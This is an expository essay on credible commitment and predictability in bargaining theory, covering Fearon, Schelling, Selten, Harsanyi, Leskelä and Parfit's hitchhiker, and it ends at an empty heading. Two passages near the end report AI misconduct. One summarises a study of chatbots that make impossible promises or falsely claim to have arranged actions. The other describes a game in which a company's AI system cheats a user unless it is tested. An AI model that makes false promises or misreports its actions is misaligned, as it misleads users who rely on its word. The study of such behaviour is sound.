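# Credible Commitment and Predictable Behaviour in Bargaining under Incomplete Information

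## Basic ideas of bargaining, information and credibility

Bargaining takes place when parties would all gain from an agreement but want different terms. For example, a union and an employer bargain over wages, and two governments bargain over a border. Much of their communication consists of threats and promises, and *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005) describes bargaining as an attempt by each side to influence what the other expects. A threat or promise can do this only if the other side believes it. It is *credible* when the other side has good reason to expect that it will be kept, and the theory of credible commitment is about where such reasons come from. Most of the theory's tools come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

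### Dividing a prize of 100

Two parties, A and B, can either agree on how to divide a prize worth 100 or fight over it. Each has a 0.5 probability of winning the fight and taking the whole prize, and fighting costs each side 10 whether it wins or loses. The expected value of fighting is therefore 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 for each side. Any split that gives A more than 40 but less than 60 also gives B more than 40, so both prefer it to fighting. These splits make up the *bargaining range*. The example is adapted from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which sets the cost at 20, so war is worth 30 to each side and the range is wider.

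Let the prize be worth 1, let p be A's chance of winning, and let c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of fighting. Fighting is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B, so both would rather accept any split that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> than fight. The width of that range is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, which depends on the costs of fighting and not on who is stronger. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.7, the range in the example moves from 40–60 to 60–80, which is worse for B, but it is still 20 wide.

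Suppose two sides fight over a prize worth 100 and each loses 10 in the fight. The winner ends up with 90 and the loser with −10. If the loser had handed over the prize at the start, the winner would have 100 and the loser 0, so both would be better off. *Conflict* here means an outcome that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached. It covers strikes and lawsuits as well as wars. The puzzle is why conflict happens when both sides can do this arithmetic beforehand. Saying that a government badly wanted the territory, or expected the war to bring more than it cost, does not explain the war, because a settlement would have brought it even more.

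The result rests on three assumptions that Fearon lists. First, there must be a true probability that A wins, even if the two sides estimate it differently. If both felt certain of victory, each would value the fight at 90 and no split could satisfy them, but rational parties would know that they cannot both be right. Second, the parties must not like gambling so much that they prefer an even chance of all or nothing to a sure half. Third, the prize must be divisible, unlike a throne. Fearon doubts that this last condition fails often, since side payments, links to other issues or a lottery can make most all-or-nothing disputes divisible. He mentions Mafia bosses who apparently assigned construction contracts by lot to avoid fighting over them.

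In the example, a coin toss for the whole prize is worth 50 to each side, ten more than a fight. Powell (2006) likewise finds that the bargaining range is not empty when the prize is indivisible, and he attributes the breakdown to commitment problems instead. The loser of the toss would get nothing, while a fight would still be worth 40, so the loser would have reason to fight unless both sides could commit in advance to honour the result. An inability to commit to the terms is also one of Fearon's two main explanations of war. The other is that the parties have private information and reasons to misrepresent it.

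### Games and equilibria

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry defines a *game* as any situation in which at least one agent can do as well as possible only by anticipating how others will respond. Each player has a *strategy*, a plan for what to do at every point where the player might have to choose, including points the game never reaches. *Payoffs* are numbers that rank the outcomes by whatever the player cares about, selfish or not.

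A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible payoff given the other players' strategies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Myerson (2009) gives the basic argument for the concept in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. If everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would prefer to do something else, so the players could not all keep believing it.

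Suppose A and B each write down a demand for a share of the prize without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise they fight. If B demands 55, A's best response is 45, because asking for less gives up part of the prize and asking for more leads to a fight worth only 40 to A. So 45 and 55 form an equilibrium, as does every other division inside the bargaining range. Two demands of 90 also form an equilibrium, because the most A can get peacefully against a demand of 90 is 10, which is less than the 40 A expects from fighting.

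This doesn't explain any real war well, since parties who can talk would presumably try again with smaller demands. But it does show that the outcome can be wasteful even when both sides play best responses. Each side fights because it correctly expects the other to be greedy.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, waste is the only equilibrium. The story that gave the game its name has a prosecutor questioning two accomplices separately, each of whom can stay silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect). Any payoffs with the right order will do. With A's payoff written first, take these:

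| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) entry, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950, and the two did not settle into constant defection. Nash, commenting on a draft, pointed out that this result did not make defection irrational in a game played only once.

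Letting the prisoners talk does not solve their problem. Suppose each promises to cooperate. Even if A believes B's promise, A still does better by defecting. Game theorists call such promises *cheap talk*. The problem remains if B moves second and can see what A has done. B may promise to answer cooperation with cooperation, but once A has cooperated, B gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. A foresees this and defects, and B ends up with 0. B is worse off because B cannot make a believable promise, which is a first sign that credibility is valuable to the party that has it.

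In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. A driver does best by driving on while the other swerves, less well if both swerve, worse by swerving alone, and worst if both drive on and crash. Each driver's best response is therefore the opposite of what they expect the other to do. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on, and a third in which both choose at random.

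Myerson describes a similar game in which two people can each claim an asset worth 99, but if both claim it, they clash and each loses 1. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each claims with probability 0.99, so they clash about 98 per cent of the time and each has an expected gain of zero. A player who could convince the other in advance that they were certain to claim would get the whole 99.

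### Threats that would not pay to carry out

Nash equilibrium has a defect that matters for the study of threats. Suppose A and B already hold 50 each, and A announces that it will fight unless B hands over 5. If B believes this, it pays, because it would keep 45 and can expect only 40 from a fight. A ends up with 55 and never has to fight, so "fight if refused" and "pay" are best responses to each other and form a Nash equilibrium.

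If B refuses, though, A has to choose between fighting, which leaves it with 40, and letting the matter drop, which leaves it with 50. A would let it drop, and B can work this out, so B has no reason to pay.

In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten built this reasoning into a stricter equilibrium concept. A *subgame* is what remains of a game from a given point of choice onward. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if the players' strategies are also an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In simple cases, one can find such an equilibrium by starting from the last choice and working backwards. The equilibrium in which B pays is not subgame perfect, because fighting is not A's best choice once B has refused.

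In Myerson's general account of the difficulty, a threat or promise often benefits its maker only by influencing the other side's choice. Once the other side has chosen, that benefit is gone and only the burden of keeping one's word remains. Slantchev's example is the NATO doctrine of massive retaliation, under which the United States threatened to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The French, among others, doubted that the United States would accept a nuclear war to defend Paris, and built their own nuclear weapons. One remedy, which Thomas Schelling made famous in 1960, is to remove or penalise one's other options beforehand.

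Some threats and promises pass Selten's test without any such step. Myerson considers a Prisoner's Dilemma followed by a second game with two equilibria, one good for both players and one bad. The players can threaten to play the bad equilibrium if either defects in the first game. Neither player gains by departing alone from either equilibrium in the second game, and the prospect of the bad one can outweigh the gain from defecting. People who expect to keep dealing with each other are often in a similar position.

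Subgame perfection may not describe people well. It implies that rational agents who meet only once never carry out a threat that would leave them worse off than dropping it. A 2019 Effective Altruism Foundation research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems contrasts this with experimental results from the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player proposes a division of a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. By Selten's standard, the second player should accept any offer, but people typically reject unfair ones, which amounts to carrying out a threat at their own expense. A proposer who knows this has good reason to offer more.

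### Not knowing whom one faces

B's refusal in the last example was safe only because B knew A's payoffs. Under *incomplete information*, some party does not know another's payoffs, strength or commitments. Suppose A may be proud, and a proud A would feel so bad about backing down after a refusal that doing so is worth only 35 to A, instead of the usual 50. Since fighting is worth 40, a proud A would fight and an ordinary A would back down.

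Suppose that, after hearing the demand, B believes A is proud with probability q. Paying leaves B with 45. Refusing gives B 40 if A is proud and 50 if A is ordinary, or 50 − 10q on average. B should therefore pay if q is above one half and refuse if q is below it. If q is 0.3, B refuses, and there is a fight three times in ten.

The example leaves out that what A does may depend on what A thinks q is, what B does may depend on what B thinks A thinks, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress in two steps. He first defined a player's *type* as, in effect, everything the player knows about itself that the others do not, including its payoffs, its resources and its beliefs about the others. He then imagined that a lottery draws the types before play begins, and that every player knows the odds but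 sees only its own result. The players then all know what game they are in and don't know only the others' types, a situation that game theorists already had methods for.

A Nash equilibrium of this enlarged game is a *Bayesian equilibrium* of the original one. It assigns every type of every player a strategy that is a best response, given how likely each opposing type is and what that type would do. In the equilibrium when q is 0.3, B refuses, a proud A fights and an ordinary A backs down.

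Harsanyi's device assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests that this assumption may be especially unrealistic for the costs of conflict, which are likely to be private. Bargainers who start from different odds may have to resolve that disagreement before they can reach a bargain.

All these equilibrium concepts also assume that, in equilibrium, each player has correct expectations about the others' strategies. B may not know whether A is proud, but B knows what a proud A and an ordinary A would each do. The definitions do not explain how B came to know this. A's announcements do little to help B tell which type A is, because an ordinary A gains from being taken for a proud one and can announce the same thing. Similarly, a second mover in the Prisoner's Dilemma who would return cooperation can promise to do so, but one who would not can make the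 same promise. This leaves the question of what makes another party correctly expect what one will do.

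## Commitment by binding moves

A *binding move* removes a party's other options, or attaches a penalty to them, so that the party will do what it said. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gave the classic account of how such moves work and became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea as a graduate student, then kept seeing it in practice during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

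### Why being unable to retreat helps

Schelling begins with a bargaining range, such as the one from 40 to 60 in the example of the prize of 100. Suppose A asks for 55. B knows that A would take 45 rather than fight, and A knows that B would too. At any split in the range, at least one side would accept less, and the other side knows it, so the payoffs alone don't determine the split. In Schelling's account, a side makes the final concession because it expects the other side not to.

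A side gains from being visibly unable to concede. If A has made itself unable to accept less than 59, B must choose between 41 and a fight worth 40 to B, so it takes the 41. Strength, money and skill in debate do not always bring the same advantage. Schelling remarks that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is obstinate.

Schelling's main example is a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he just says that he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim is now true, and he only needs to show the seller the bet.

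The seller must know about the bet. Otherwise he may hold out for $17,000, and the buyer, who would now lose money at that price, has to refuse. The buyer must also make the bet before the seller commits himself. If the seller has already bound himself to take no less than $19,000, there is no sale.

### Commitments, threats and promises

The bet fixes the buyer's position whatever the seller does, and Schelling compares it to having the first move in a game. A threat instead depends on what the other side does. In the earlier example, B could ignore A's threat to fight over a payment of 5, because A would get 40 from fighting and 50 from backing down. Suppose A first deposits 15 with a third party and agrees to lose it if B refuses and A does not fight. Backing down would then leave A with 35, so A would fight if B refused, and B therefore pays. A gets its deposit back and ends up with 55.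 A could not have achieved this by binding itself to fight whether or not B paid, since B would then gain nothing by paying.

Schelling distinguishes such threats from statements like "we will fight if you attack us" made by a speaker who would want to fight anyway. That speaker is only informing the other side of incentives that already exist.

Schelling defines a promise as a commitment to the other party in the bargain. An agreement needs one whenever it leaves somebody with a reason to cheat later. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, the second mover's promise to cooperate becomes credible if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the 1 that the second mover would gain by defecting. Schelling points out that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued. This right helps them borrow, because few people would lend money to a company that they could not sue.

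Some promises are very hard to make binding. A kidnapper may want to release his victim, and the victim would gladly promise not to identify him, but neither can find a way to make the promise hold. Schelling suggests that the victim could confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other.

Many threats also need a promise. B has little reason to hand over 5 if A may fight anyway or come back for another 5 tomorrow. Myerson argues that deterrence between nations likewise requires both a threat to punish aggressors and a promise to treat others better.

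### Removing options

The most direct binding move is to make backing down impossible. In Chicken, a driver can speed up until he can no longer stop, and the other driver has to yield once he realises this. Schelling borrows a legal term to describe the second driver's position, saying he now has the "last clear chance" to avoid the accident. A small force of troops with no line of escape can work in a similar way, because the attacker cannot hope that they will quietly withdraw.

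If the other driver doesn't notice or also can't stop, the two cars crash, and the first driver can't prevent it. The threatened side can also make a binding move first. In Schelling's example, a police officer writes a car's number on a numbered ticket that nobody can erase before he speaks to the driver, so it is too late for the driver to threaten him.

### Forfeits to a third party

A forfeit leaves the other options open but makes them expensive. However, the third party may agree to cancel it. In the house example, the seller can offer the man who took the bet a small sum to release the buyer. If the man refuses, he will get nothing, because the seller will sell for $16,000. He does better to accept, which removes the buyer's commitment. Schelling's remedies are to bet with so many people that nobody could bring them all into the negotiation, or to use a firm whose business depends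 on never renegotiating.

A's deposit of 15 has the same weakness. Suppose B refuses to pay. A can fight and get 40, or pay the third party 2 to cancel the penalty and keep 48. The third party prefers 2 to nothing, so A and the third party cancel it. B can foresee this, so B refuses to pay.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, generalise the problem by showing that if the contract can cover every outcome and nothing hinders renegotiation, only the subgame perfect outcomes of the original game survive, so the contract achieves nothing. They also find a case where a contract still works. A responder in an Ultimatum Game gains 1 by accepting a low offer and 3 by accepting a generous one. She signs a contract under which she pays a third party 1 more if she accepts an offer than if she rejects it. She is then indifferent between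 accepting and rejecting a low offer, so she can reject it, and a proposer who expects this makes the generous offer.

After a mean offer, the responder and the third party would both gain by changing the contract. But if the third party cannot see the offer, it may suspect that she has received the generous one and wants to pay less. It therefore refuses to renegotiate, and her threat stands. This does not work in every game. In a version of the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, Gerratana and Koçkesen find that renegotiation leaves only the subgame perfect outcome.

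Forfeits usually depend on courts to enforce them. Myerson notes that this leaves open why officials punish people who break contracts and no one else. His answer is that officials hold privileged positions, which they can expect to lose if they neglect their duties.

### Public pledges

A party can also stake its reputation. Schelling describes union officials who want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60. They tell their members that the firm can afford $2 and that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. The officials may then lose their jobs if they settle for less, and the firm can see this.

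The pledge binds the officials only if the members learn both what the officials demanded and what they got. The firm may therefore insist on secret talks, or offer fringe benefits that nobody can compare with a wage of $2. It can also help the officials find an excuse, for instance by arguing that a smaller rise is consistent with the principle behind the demand.

A credible pledge leaves little room for interpretation. In 1950, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. It had not settled how much each country would otherwise get, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had kept its word. Schelling says the pledge therefore lacked plausibility.

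Dividing a bargain into small steps can make up for a lack of reputation. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first risks being cheated. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to continue as long as more instalments remain.

### Delegation

A party can also commit by sending an agent who is already bound. For example, a board may authorise a buyer's agent to spend no more than $16,000 and not meet again for months. An agent may also have different incentives from the party it represents. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has many more accidents to settle and needs a reputation for carrying out such threats. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives salespeople, lawyers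 and sports agents as further examples.

Economists have applied the idea to company managers since John Vickers did so in 1985. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models two owners who care only about profit but can each pay their manager partly for sales revenue. The managers learn each other's contracts and then decide how much to produce. A manager rewarded for sales produces more, and the rival manager, expecting this to lower the price, produces less.

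Suppose both firms sell the same good, its price is 40 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Fershtman and Judd's formulas then lead both owners to put a weight of 0.4 on profit and 0.6 on revenue, which makes a manager act as if a unit cost only 4. The firms' profits, with A's first, are:

| | B rewards profit only | B also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| **A rewards profit only** | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
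| **A also rewards sales** | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each owner gains by rewarding sales whatever the other does, and both end up with 72 instead of 100.

The result reverses if the firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price. If a manager is known to charge high prices, the rival has a reason to charge more too, so the owners discourage their managers from pursuing sales and both owners earn more. Binding moves by both sides can therefore help or hurt them, depending on how each responds to the other.

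Chopin, in *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, tested a model of this kind against actual pay and failed to confirm its predictions, though most firms did reward managers for profit. One possible reason is that rivals often don't know what is in a manager's contract. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that under standard conditions hidden contracts do not change which outcomes are Nash equilibria. But some Nash equilibria rest on threats that a player would not gain by carrying out, and Gerratana and Koçkesen report that a hidden contract can sustain these equilibria if nobody can renegotiate it. Such a contract can support a threat that the other side already expects, but it cannot create that expectation.

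### Automatic mechanisms

A machine or a fixed procedure can remove a decision from everyone's control. Robbers gain nothing by threatening bank staff if a time lock keeps the vault shut. A secret ballot protects voters from intimidation because they cannot prove how they voted. It also prevents them from selling their votes, since they cannot credibly promise a buyer how they will vote.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) studies a newer device, the smart contract, which is a blockchain program that runs by itself and that its creator can no longer control. Its contents are usually public, so the commitment can be visible as well as irrevocable, as Schelling required. In the paper's example, one player has a coin and the other can trigger nuclear annihilation. Normally the first player keeps the coin, because nobody would carry out such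 a threat. If the second player can first deploy a program that triggers annihilation unless they receive the coin, the first player hands over the coin.

They contrast this with the secret letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. The letters deter an attacker only to the extent that the attacker can guess their contents and expects the commanders to obey them.

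Automatic devices carry out a threat even if it has failed or was a mistake. They can also make extortion easier for whoever deploys one first. Landis and Schwartzbach examined two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete. In one, a seller could use a program to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that had arrived, so that the buyer lost a deposit, but the other was immune to this attack.

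### Devices that usually fail to bind

Most real commitment devices are less reliable than a smart contract. Voters may accept an excuse for a broken pledge, and a court may not enforce a penalty. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks whether a device can still be useful if it rarely works.

In Tatur's model, a buyer and a seller each name a price and try to commit to it. Each attempt succeeds with a small probability, and the other side cannot see whether it has. If the seller has named the higher price, a party whose attempt failed can insist on its own price or compromise. They settle in between if both compromise, and there is no sale if both insist. A party that insists gains a little if the other side compromises, but loses the whole deal if the other side is committed. As long as the two prices are close together, this risk makes both parties compromise if neither is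 committed, and where they settle depends on the prices they named.

The division of the gains from trade depends on how likely each side is to be bound relative to the other. Suppose a buyer and a seller are equally good at haggling and neither minds risk. If the seller's chance of being bound is 3 in 1,000 and the buyer's is 1 in 1,000, the seller gets about three quarters of the gains.

Tatur's leading example is the Greek debt negotiation of 2015. In May, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras said there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour issues. In July, he accepted a rescue package of 86 billion euros on terms that included pension cuts and a freer labour market. Tatur suggests that the government hoped its pledges would improve the final compromise even if few people believed them. The case cannot show whether the pledges helped, since nobody knows what terms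 Greece would have got without them.

### Shifting power and the missing promise

Fearon shows that the lack of a binding move can also cause a war, even when the two sides know everything about each other. Suppose A and B contest a prize of 100 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war keeps the prize from then on. B would win a war now with probability 0.7, but later with probability only 0.1, because A is growing stronger. War costs each side 10.

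A war now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to B and 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to A. If they keep the peace, A can give B at most the whole prize of 100 today. In the second period, a war would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to B, so A can keep everything without B attacking. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to B, so B attacks now.

A binding promise would prevent this. If A could commit to give B 100 now and 35 later, B would have 135 instead of 130, and A would have 65 instead of 50. But when the 35 came due, A would do better to keep it. B fights because it correctly predicts what A will do, not because it misjudges A or suspects it of hidden hostility. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it would have to accept later, not a later attack.

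He adds that there would be no need for war now if B could commit to fight later rather than accept worse terms. With these numbers, that commitment would not prevent war now. A later war would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 to A, so even a binding threat could get B no more than 20 then, or 120 in all.

Fearon finds some of this reasoning in July 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. He does not think this alone caused the war, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large and rapid shifts in power also explain wars over strategic territory and wars in which attacking first brings an advantage. In 1939, for example, Finland refused to give the Soviet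 Union some tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more.

A rising state that cannot make a binding promise may be able to give away some of its future strength instead. Suppose A transfers enough territory or weapons to raise B's later chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.45. A later war would then be worth 35 to B, so A would have to offer B that much. If A also gives up today's prize, B gets 135 from peace and does not attack. A ends up with 65 instead of 50 because it has weakened itself. Fearon thinks European powers sometimes did something similar when a state that had gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains.

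## Commitment as being predicted accurately

A binding move works only by changing what the other side expects. In Schelling's house sale, if the seller knew the buyer well enough to be sure he would pay no more than $16,000, the buyer would not need the bet. This suggests a broader idea of commitment, which covers any way of getting others to expect what one will do.

### Leskelä's definition

Anni Leskelä's 2020 essay *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses how future AI systems might make deals with one another. It defines *commitment ability* as an agent's ability to give others "a model of its relevant actions and future behavior" that matches the agent's model of itself, or its "genuine intentions". Leskelä recognises that people usually mean something narrower by commitment, and she calls binding devices *commitment mechanisms*.

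Leskelä's definition involves what an agent will do, what it expects to do (its *self-model*) and what others expect it to do. It requires only that others' expectations match the self-model. Suppose a union leader sincerely expects to hold out for a wage of $2, convinces the firm of this, and then gives in on the second day of a strike. The firm's model of him matched his self-model, but both were wrong. Leskelä therefore adds that errors in the self-model should ideally be too small to affect the bargaining much.

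The phrase "genuine intentions" raises a further difficulty, because people do not always expect to do what they intend. A smoker may genuinely intend to quit and also expect to fail. If a friend believes the smoker will quit, the friend's model matches the smoker's intention but not the smoker's self-model. In bargaining, the self-model is the better standard, since the other side is affected by what the agent does.

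A promise can also create a false expectation even if no one changes their mind. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbots that promise things they cannot do, such as sending a reminder tomorrow when the program runs only after the user writes. It tests 293 requests that invite such promises. When the chatbots had no tools and no information about what happens after a reply, four small downloadable models failed in 45.9 per cent of responses, either by making an impossible promise or by claiming to have arranged the action. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4 per cent, though it also graded all the responses, including its own. Telling the small models that they could not act between messages cut their failures nearly in half. A penalty for breaking the promise would not help the user, because the program will not be running when the reminder is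 due.

Leskelä allows the models to be probabilistic and to depend on what others do. In the earlier example where A demands 5, B does better to pay if A would fight after more than half of refusals. B doesn't need to be certain of a fight, as long as it has the odds right. Its model must also predict how A's behaviour depends on whether B pays, because paying makes sense only if it reduces the chance of a fight.

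### Four test cases

An agent can be bound, predictable, or both. Of the four cases below, three come from the game of Chicken, and in the fourth an agent promises to leave its neighbour alone.

| Case | What the agent will do | What it expects to do | What others expect | Binding move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel thrown out unseen | drive on | drive on | perhaps swerve | yes |
| Known coward | swerve | swerve | swerve | no |
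| Believed bluffer | swerve | swerve | drive on | no |
| Hidden device | leave the neighbour alone | leave the neighbour alone | leave the neighbour alone | no |

A driver who throws out the steering wheel gains nothing if the other driver doesn't see it. In Myerson's game over an asset worth 99, a player who secretly binds himself to claim the asset still faces a rival who claims it 99 times in 100, so his expected gain stays at zero. Leskelä gives a real example of a poorly advertised commitment, a system that the Soviet Union presumably built to retaliate on sensor readings alone, with minimal human intervention. She calls the decision not to tell outsiders much about it "inexplicable".

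In a game of Chicken, a known coward could drive on, but everyone, including him, knows that he won't. His opponent therefore drives on, and the coward gets the worst result short of a crash. His model of himself matches other people's model of him perfectly, so such a match does not imply firmness, and it does not always benefit the person being predicted. He may still lack the *ability* in Leskelä's definition, because an ability is something one can choose not to use, and he may be unable to hide his fear. If he could choose when to let others read him, he would hide his fear before the game and show his honesty when he wanted a loan.

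A successful bluffer in a game of Chicken would swerve if tested, but his opponent expects him to drive on and swerves first. He gains as much as he would have from a visible binding move, even though his opponent is wrong about him. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) similarly observes that it may be best for someone to appear trustworthy without being so, keeping most promises to preserve the appearance and breaking some in secret. Being predicted accurately is therefore not the only source of bargaining power. However, the bluffer has to back down if anyone tests him, and where bluffing is common, people have reason to doubt honest threats and promises too.

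The hidden device illustrates a problem that Leskelä raises against her own definition. Suppose A promises to leave B alone and lets B examine A's plans as closely as it likes. A really will do nothing more to B, but last week it started a machine that will destroy B's crops tomorrow. B can predict A's future behaviour perfectly and will still lose its crops. Leskelä agrees that hiding such a process goes against the spirit of commitment. But she thinks it would be impossibly strict to require that agents hide no relevant context at all, because even tiny differences between two agents' beliefs might matter, and finding them all could take too much work.

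A narrower rule could require agents to reveal anything they have started themselves that bears on the promise. This would cover the machine, but not a case where A merely knows that a flood is coming. B would also need some way to check that A had followed the rule, and examining A may not reveal a machine that is no longer part of A. Binding moves do no better, because a penalty for attacking B from today onward does not stop a machine that A started last week.

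### How prediction can replace binding

B acts on what it expects A to do. Suppose B's expectation *tracks* A's policy, meaning that B would expect something else if A's policy were different. A's policy then affects what B does. A can therefore gain from having a policy of keeping its word, even if, when the time comes, A is free to break it and would do better by breaking it.

The argument requires B's prediction to depend on how A decides, not merely to be correct. If B trusts everybody, B will be right about an honest A but would have trusted a dishonest A too, so A's honesty does not benefit A. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum. If both are pink, that is a coincidence, and one would still be pink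 if the other were green. A reliable predictor is connected to an agent in the way the calculators' answers are connected, because it contains an accurate representation of how the agent decides.

Nash equilibrium assumes that the other players' strategies stay fixed when one player considers changing its own. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) drops that assumption. In its opening example, two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other, and each has to discuss the decision with its board, so the other firm may find out. A firm that expects the other to learn of a planned lawsuit and sue in response may do better not to sue.

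The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much leakage this takes. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. Suppose that if A decides to defect, B will notice with probability p and defect too. A then gets 3 with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p, or 3 − 3p on average, which is less than 2 if p is more than one third. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) finds that the same assumption accounts for many regularities in how people play the Prisoner's Dilemma and other social dilemmas. This fits the idea that people expect others to sense their guilt, but people may also cooperate because they care about each other.

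*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies players who can simulate another player to find out what it will do. In its example, Alice considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. She and Bobble each gain $25,000 if the system is honest, but if it is not, she loses her savings and Bobble takes $150,000. She expects Bobble to cheat, so she declines.

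Bobble then shares enough of the system's code for Alice to test it at a cost of $7,000, and the system cannot behave differently when tested. In one equilibrium, Alice tests with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly, while Bobble cheats with probability 0.07. Bobble would always cheat if Alice tested less often, and the test would not be worth its price if Bobble cheated less often. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. In another equilibrium, Alice expects Bobble to cheat and walks away without testing, so being able to test the system does not guarantee that she will trust Bobble.

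If someone paid Alice to run the test, she would always run it. Bobble would then in effect choose first, with Alice seeing its choice, and would do best by being honest. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, subsidised simulation puts the simulated player in the position of someone who has visibly committed to an action. Bobble could still have installed a dishonest system, but it gains from honesty because Alice would have noticed.

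### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's best-known example of the value of being predictable concerns a man whose car breaks down at midnight in the desert. The only other driver nearby is a stranger. He offers her a large reward for taking him home, but can pay her only once they get there. He is *transparent*, meaning a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. He also never does anything he believes will be worse for himself.

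Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he will not pay. He knows this, so his promise to pay is a lie, and the driver can tell. She leaves him in the desert. If he had been disposed to keep promises even at a cost to himself, she would have rescued him.

Parfit argues that the man cannot save himself by deciding, in the desert, to pay his rescuer later, because people cannot decide to do what they know they will not do. The man can decide to pay only if he believes that he sometimes acts against his own interest, and Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true.

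Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the ride costs $1,000, that dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Suppose she is equally accurate about liars and honest people. Someone who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. Someone who would not pay, but says he would, has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

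The man would still do better by being someone who pays if the driver were a far worse judge than this. If her accuracy is r, being someone who pays gives him a smaller expected loss when 1,000r + 1,000,000(1 − r) is less than 1,000,000r, which holds when r is above about 50.03 per cent. The threshold is this close to chance because the payment is so small compared with the value of the man's life. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* likewise points out that a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces is enough to create the problem.

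Philosophers disagree about whether the hitchhiker should pay once he is safe. Causal decision theory recommends the act that will cause the best results. Once he is in the city, paying only loses him $1,000, so the theory recommends keeping the money. Evidential decision theory recommends the act he would most like to learn he had performed. In the city, learning that he had paid would be bad news, so this theory also recommends keeping the money. Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*, on which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The driver's prediction depends on that same procedure, so the agent pays. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had precommitted.

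Parfit agrees that it would be rational to make oneself trustworthy, but denies that this makes the later payment rational. In his analogy, an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally under its influence.

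The driver cares only about whether the man will pay, so she does not have to settle this dispute. But the dispute does affect what he has to do before he meets her. On Parfit's view, he must change his disposition, perhaps by changing what he believes about rationality. An agent that already follows functional decision theory does not need to prepare.

### Formal and effective precommitment

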